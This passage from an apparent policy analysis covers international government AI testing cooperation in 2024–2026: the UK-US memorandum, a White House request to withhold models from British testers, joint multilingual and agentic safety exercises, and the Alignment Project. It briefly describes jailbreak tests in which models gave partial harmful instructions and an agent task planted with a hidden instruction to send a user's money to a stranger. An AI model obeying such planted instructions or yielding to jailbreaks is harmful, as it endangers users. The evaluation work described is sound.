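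The memorandum is harder to credit for the decision to run tests at all, since both institutes existed to test models. At most, it may have led them to combine two sets of tests into a joint report. This was useful to readers, who could find the results and methods in one place, but it was only a small part of what the two institutes produced. Nobody can measure the memorandum's effect, because no similar pair of institutes without one had the same access to the same companies.

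### The request to withhold models

In 2026 the US government began to control who could use new American models. In June, days after unveiling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials feared hackers could use such models to find flaws in important computer networks. The administration partly lifted the ban on Mythos 5 after two weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI limited another new model to customers the administration had approved.

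The ban came from the Commerce Department, whose secretary had signed the memorandum with Britain two years earlier. President Donald Trump had also signed an order that month giving federal agencies up to 30 days to review the most advanced models before release. The order described companies' participation as voluntary. By July the administration was dictating which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

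Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The company had given the model to similar American organisations. The institute was still working with OpenAI, and tested its Astra that same week, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

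On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies had launched three more models two days before Politico's report, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists them among those affected.

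| Model | Developer | Launch in 2026 | The British institute's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | Withheld, and not on public release |
| Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the request |

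The exact date of the request is unclear. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents it as the reason Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. If that is right, the White House must have acted by about the beginning of September. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The Astra test doesn't necessarily contradict that, because US agencies may have finished with the model before the British institute began.

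The British institute's loss of access is certain only for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Stan reports that Anthropic seemed to have complied, while OpenAI declined to comment. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. When a company sells a model to the public, the institute can still test it as a customer and loses only the chance to find problems before release. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved partners, so the institute could not test it that way.

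The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That makes some sense for a model that is good at finding flaws in software, because the government could repair its own networks before more people had the model. It is a much better reason for restricting Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, than for holding back models about to go on general sale. A testing institute in an allied country is also an unlikely source of attacks, though each extra organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. The official's other reason, that "they're American companies", suggests the White House also wanted to establish who had first claim on the models.

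### Why access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times, developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By 11 October the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for up to 40 days, counting from its launch.

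The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher. Neither Butcher's summary nor the Reuters story in The Straits Times mentions the memorandum, though short news reports could have omitted it and Narayan may have raised it in private. But judging by its public summary, the memorandum would have given him little support for his case. The governments had planned to share information and test at least one public model together, and neither plan entitled Britain to see unreleased models.

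Britain also had many other ways to make its case. Trump and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico published its report. American policy may also have been changing independently of Britain. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the US government was becoming more willing to regulate AI, it might also have become more willing to let an ally test American models.

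The partnership could still have helped indirectly. By 2026 the British institute had several years' experience of testing American models, including joint work with American officials, and Narayan could point to that record. If the memorandum strengthened that record, it contributed somewhat to the reversal. The evidence for this is thin, and ordinary diplomacy between close allies is enough to explain the reversal. The memorandum clearly did not prevent the interruption, even though neither government had withdrawn from it.

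The episode also showed that the American institute may have little control over the partnership. A White House office made the request, and a British minister lobbied to reverse it. In November, PBS News reported that American institute staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the institute is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. The arrangement could help the British institute if it brings its counterpart closer to decision-makers. It could also mean that American testers need political approval for joint work they once arranged themselves.

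### Depending on companies for the models

Researchers who cooperate under an ordinary science agreement usually control what they share. The American and Chinese battery engineers, for example, could pool their test data because they had produced it themselves. An AI safety institute owns its tests but not the models, so two institutes can examine an unreleased model only with the consent of a private company that is not a party to their agreement.

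Companies have reasons to give the institute access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and developers would much rather a government tester found these than a hacker. Stan reports that Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, so it can offer expertise that a company might struggle to hire. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it wanted to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible, so its own reluctance may not have been the main obstacle in this case.

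The US government also depends on voluntary cooperation, but the developers operate under its laws, and in June it showed that it could stop foreigners from using their models. Britain has no comparable power. The British institute therefore needs a company to agree and the White House not to object, while its American counterpart mainly needs the company's agreement. The October reversal removed the White House's objection but did not require any developer to share a model.

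Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say would require new legislation. Such a law might work for a product that a company wants to sell in Britain, because the government could make testing a condition of sale. It would help much less with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. If Washington also forbade the company to share the model, the company could not obey both governments and would probably stay out of the British market.

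The memorandum's modest plan to test a publicly accessible model looks more sensible after this dispute. The institutes would learn about that model's dangers too late to prevent its release, but they could correct differences in their methods before the next model is released. They could also continue this work if the White House blocked access to unreleased models again.

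## Joint tests, funded research and shared standards among other governments

Outside the UK-US partnership, the clearest record of governments testing AI models together comes from the network of AI safety institutes rather than from bilateral agreements. The network's members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It has run three joint exercises. In the first, a small exercise with Singapore in the autumn of 2024, British and American testers compared their methods on a publicly available model.

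### Three joint exercises

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Tests | What the testers did differently next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension and a test in 14 languages | Agreed on prompts and software before the hacking tests |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | Used two automated judges instead of one and recorded more about each answer |
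| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Two unnamed models in each part | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking | No later exercise published by November 2026 |

In the first, pilot exercise, all three institutes gave the same primary-school maths problems to Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. The model initially scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States' (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

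The scores varied widely even though the teams gave the same model the same questions. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to two settings. The first limited how much text the model could write while reasoning. A model that reaches the limit halfway through a calculation never gives an answer and loses a mark for a problem it might have solved. The second setting controlled how the scoring software picked out the final answer. A program that looks for "18", for example, might reject "$18.00". Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent after the correction.

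The three countries got different scores on the reading test, and no correction could remove the gap. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. With simpler instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. All three scores are valid, but the American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what it does without much help. A government that received only one of the scores could easily misjudge the model.

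The UK-US test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published a day earlier, did not allow such a comparison on hacking. The pilot is also closer to the joint test on a publicly accessible model that the UK and US promised in their memorandum. But Singapore helped to lead the pilot, and the network does not credit any bilateral agreement in its account.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated 699 English prompts, some only partly, into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts on two models, and speakers of each language checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, by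 no more than about 10 to 15 per cent. Both models were worst at resisting jailbreaks. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, a model would warn the user but then give part of the harmful instructions.

These results come from a single run per language and, in most languages, only a few reviewers. Vij and colleagues also don't say which model got which score, so their findings are of little use in choosing between the two. The exercise was more useful for working out how to run such tests.

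Britain led a separate set of hacking tests in February 2025, which the pilot visibly influenced. The members agreed on their prompts in advance and used Inspect, the British institute's software, to run the tests and examine the transcripts. They report in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) that this sped up their review and saved them from reconciling their results afterwards.

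The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. It was the network's largest, with about 1,500 tasks across nine languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task, an agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The two models' best pass rates in any language were about 57 and 35 per cent, compared with up to 99 per cent in the network's earlier tests of models in conversation.

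*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. The low pass rates therefore reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour, which makes the comparison with conversation less alarming than it looks.

The institutes also tested whether a language model could replace human reviewers. The two automated judges disagreed with the reviewers on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and in most languages they were more lenient. An institute that relies on a lenient judge to test many models cheaply will pass some unsafe ones.

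In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran two models with the same settings, and then each changed some of the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce hardly increased its success. UK AISI warns that this might not hold for more capable models, and the finding is probably already out of date, because today's agents can work for far longer. A more durable finding was that the agents ran into faults in their simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so testers who did not read the transcripts could have underestimated the agents.

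### Who did the work

Vij and colleagues credit 46 contributors, more than 30 of whom also worked on the third exercise, which had 70 contributors. Many of the testers therefore came to know their counterparts over several months. The European officials in Boekholt's study considered such familiarity one of the main reasons agreements succeed.

The institutes did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies what each member did in all three exercises. The lead institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the third. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any exercise. Canadian staff translated prompts, checked answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi.

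Kenya's role grew between the exercises. In February 2025 its staff mainly checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili, but in July they also wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks. Singapore ran these tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way does not enable an institute to run a test by itself. They recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead part of the exercise.

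Canada and Kenya may have preferred a smaller role, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing the work also makes sense when one institute has the computers and another has the Kiswahili speakers. But if every member is meant to be able to repeat the others' tests, the exercises have shown this ability for only some of them.

### What bilateral agreements added to the network

Bilateral agreements seem to have made little difference to these exercises. Kenya took part without belonging to any of the eight agreements compared earlier. Australia ran tests alongside Britain in July 2025, ten months before the two governments signed their memorandum promising joint research. Crediting the memorandum with joint tests held after May 2026 would be the selection error described at the start.

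An agreement also did not guarantee participation. The United States had a memorandum with Britain but took no part in the third exercise. Singapore and the European Union planned joint tests in their November 2024 agreement and worked together in both 2025 exercises. But they also became founding members of the network that month, and membership alone is enough to explain their cooperation.

A network also needs fewer documents, since ten members would have to sign 45 bilateral agreements to cover every pair. Bilateral agreements are probably more useful for work that ten governments cannot easily share, such as testing unreleased models, which a developer is more likely to entrust to two institutes than to ten. Britain and the United States tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, whereas the network's first two exercises used models that anyone could download.

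### From joint tests to common guidance

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025. The network has since spent much of its effort on guidance. The American institute hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on. For example, evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they start, and should report how uncertain their results are. Few competent testers would have disputed these points, so the agreement may not have changed what many of them do. The participants did not reach consensus on the more practical question of how flexible a template for test reports should be.

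The guidance that followed, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), is more specific, and much of it matches what the institutes had learned from the exercises. Under this guidance, evaluators should score all models by the same criteria but can vary the prompts to find the best each model can do. This distinction would have helped readers interpret the pilot's three reading scores. Evaluators should also check an automated judge against human reviewers on a sample of answers.

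The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated testing, and directs readers to Inspect and to Moonshot, the software that Singapore used in the exercises. NIST (2026) had already noted that the San Diego consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts. So some of what looks like a joint standard is American practice that the other members have accepted and could have adopted without belonging to a network.

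The members wrote the guidance for outside evaluators, and it does not show how they run their own tests. It also omits most of what is specific to testing agents, the subject of their largest exercise. After the Seoul meeting, the AI Security Institute said that the network would address agent testing next. The institutes in Singapore, Canada and France have separately published papers on questions left open in San Diego.

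The United States has also published mappings between its AI risk guidance and that of Singapore and Japan. A mapping matches the recommendations in one document with those in the other, so a company that has followed one can see what else it must do to follow both. Neither government has to change its guidance. A mapping leads to shared practice only if companies or testers use it to avoid doing the same work twice, and publishing one is no evidence that they do. The joint exercises are better evidence of common methods, because staff from several institutes used the same prompts, software and scoring rules.

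### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It launched the fund in July 2025 with backing from governments, companies and charities. The Government of Canada (2025) put the total at C$29 million (£15.9 million), of which Canada contributed C$1 million.

The fund was large for its field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the biggest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others had joined, bringing the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted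 101, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. If it spent the full £27 million on those projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

Canada's money went to four projects led by Canadian researchers. Each grant is C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). At the exchange rate in the Canadian announcement, that is about £90,000, a fifth of the project's average grant. The four grants total C$660,000 for the first year, so C$1 million would not cover a second year for all of them.

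One of the four teams is using game theory to control groups of AI agents, and another is estimating the risk of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Brooks names one Canadian leader for each project and no British partner. The Alignment Project has international funders but can pay researchers in each country to work separately, whereas the binational foundations of the United States and Israel accept only joint teams.

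The British institute offers grant holders computing power and advice from its own researchers, and some of this may be real collaboration that a count of joint papers would miss. The first papers have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), published in September, acknowledges support from the Alignment Project and another funder. The Canadian grants were only seven months old by then, so it is too early to judge them by their publications.

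Canada could have funded its four projects alone. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the research programme behind them awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, more than twice what Canada gave to the Alignment Project. Joining the British fund gave the Canadian researchers access to the institute's advisers and may have attracted stronger applications, but both benefits are hard to measure without knowing which projects Canada would otherwise have chosen.

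The project's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round would open that summer. By August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. A fund that depends on new pledges can miss a round more easily than one with an endowment, such as BARD.

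### What Britain and Canada achieved before the renewal

Britain and Canada announced their first AI safety partnership in May 2024, six months before Canada set up its institute. By the time they renewed it in October 2026, they had cooperated a reasonable amount, given how new Canada's institute was. Staff from both institutes had worked on two of the network's exercises, Canada had paid into the Alignment Project, and both countries had belonged to the network while it produced its guidance.

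It is much harder to identify anything the two institutes did because of their agreement. All the tests took place through the network, and Britain invited many funders besides Canada to join the Alignment Project. The Canadian government did not mention the 2024 agreement when it announced its contribution, though ministers usually like to show that an earlier promise has produced results.

In the renewal, the Cabinet Office lists no joint test, paper or grant as a result of the first agreement. The only recent joint action it describes is a June 2026 statement calling on organisations to prepare for AI-related cyber risks, made through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance decades older than either institute.

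The agreement may have helped in ways that neither government has made public. The institutes could have exchanged confidential test results, or Canadian officials might have found it easier to justify funding a British programme. In the renewal, the governments promise "strengthened" information-sharing, which suggests they were already sharing some. But the network and the Alignment Project alone would probably have led to much the same outputs on record.

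### The United States and China

China is not a member of the network. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as the country's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its researchers can run the same public tests as the network's members, but the two groups would have no routine way to compare code and transcripts, which is how the pilot's errors were found.

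Official contacts between the United States and China have produced statements, but neither government has announced any joint tests. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI and did not issue a joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement could matter more than any joint paper if both countries keep to it, but it doesn't call for their researchers to work together.

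In 2025 the Trump administration moved away from international work on AI risks, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Contacts between researchers continued, and in March 2026 members of the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate the most advanced AI. Four months later the Pentagon blacklisted Fudan, which will probably make American universities more cautious about working with it, even on safety.

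Rivals also have technical reasons to choose carefully what they work on together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that some safety techniques can also make AI systems more capable. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would be as useful to a military planner as to a safety tester. Common ways of checking test results seem safer to share than the tests themselves, because a test for dangerous hacking skills could help someone train a model in them.

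Experts can work together across borders without a bilateral agreement if enough governments support a common project. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for this series of reports, but the experts decided what went into the report. Such a review can give governments a common account of the evidence, though it does not involve testing models together.

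### How much researchers cooperate without an agreement

Judging whether an AI safety agreement increases joint research requires knowing how many AI safety papers researchers in the two countries were already writing together. The available figures give only authors by country. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, 58 per cent of the most-cited articles had American authors, 20 per cent had Chinese authors and 15 per cent had European ones. An article can count towards more than one of these shares, but the figures do not show how many do.

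Research on bias in AI is a related field with better data. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts papers with authors in each country and in each pair of countries.

| Partner of the United States | Partner's papers on AI bias | Written jointly with Americans | Joint share of partner's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 79 | 29 | 37 per cent |
| Germany | 60 | 14 | 23 per cent |
| China | 60 | 13 | 22 per cent |

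Chinese researchers co-wrote papers with Americans about as often as German researchers did, although Germany is an American ally and China is a rival. The numbers are small, but they suggest that political relations alone do not determine who collaborates. Canadians co-wrote 17 papers with Americans, more than either group.

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 papers together across all areas of AI in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). They did so without an agreement devoted to AI. More recently, Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* found 141 US-China papers at the leading AI conference in 2025, up from 134 the year before. Their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent because the conference had grown.

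The network's two largest exercises, by contrast, each led to one main research report. The number is small partly because a single report can represent months of work by 70 people in nine institutes, but it also shows how little of the world's joint AI research passes through government partnerships. An agreement could double the number of papers two institutes write together without noticeably changing the total for their countries.

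Even a larger effect would be hard to detect because the numbers are small. If researchers in two countries normally write about 17 joint papers on a subject in a given period, chance alone will often move the count up or down by four, or about a quarter. If an agreement raised the count by that much, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.
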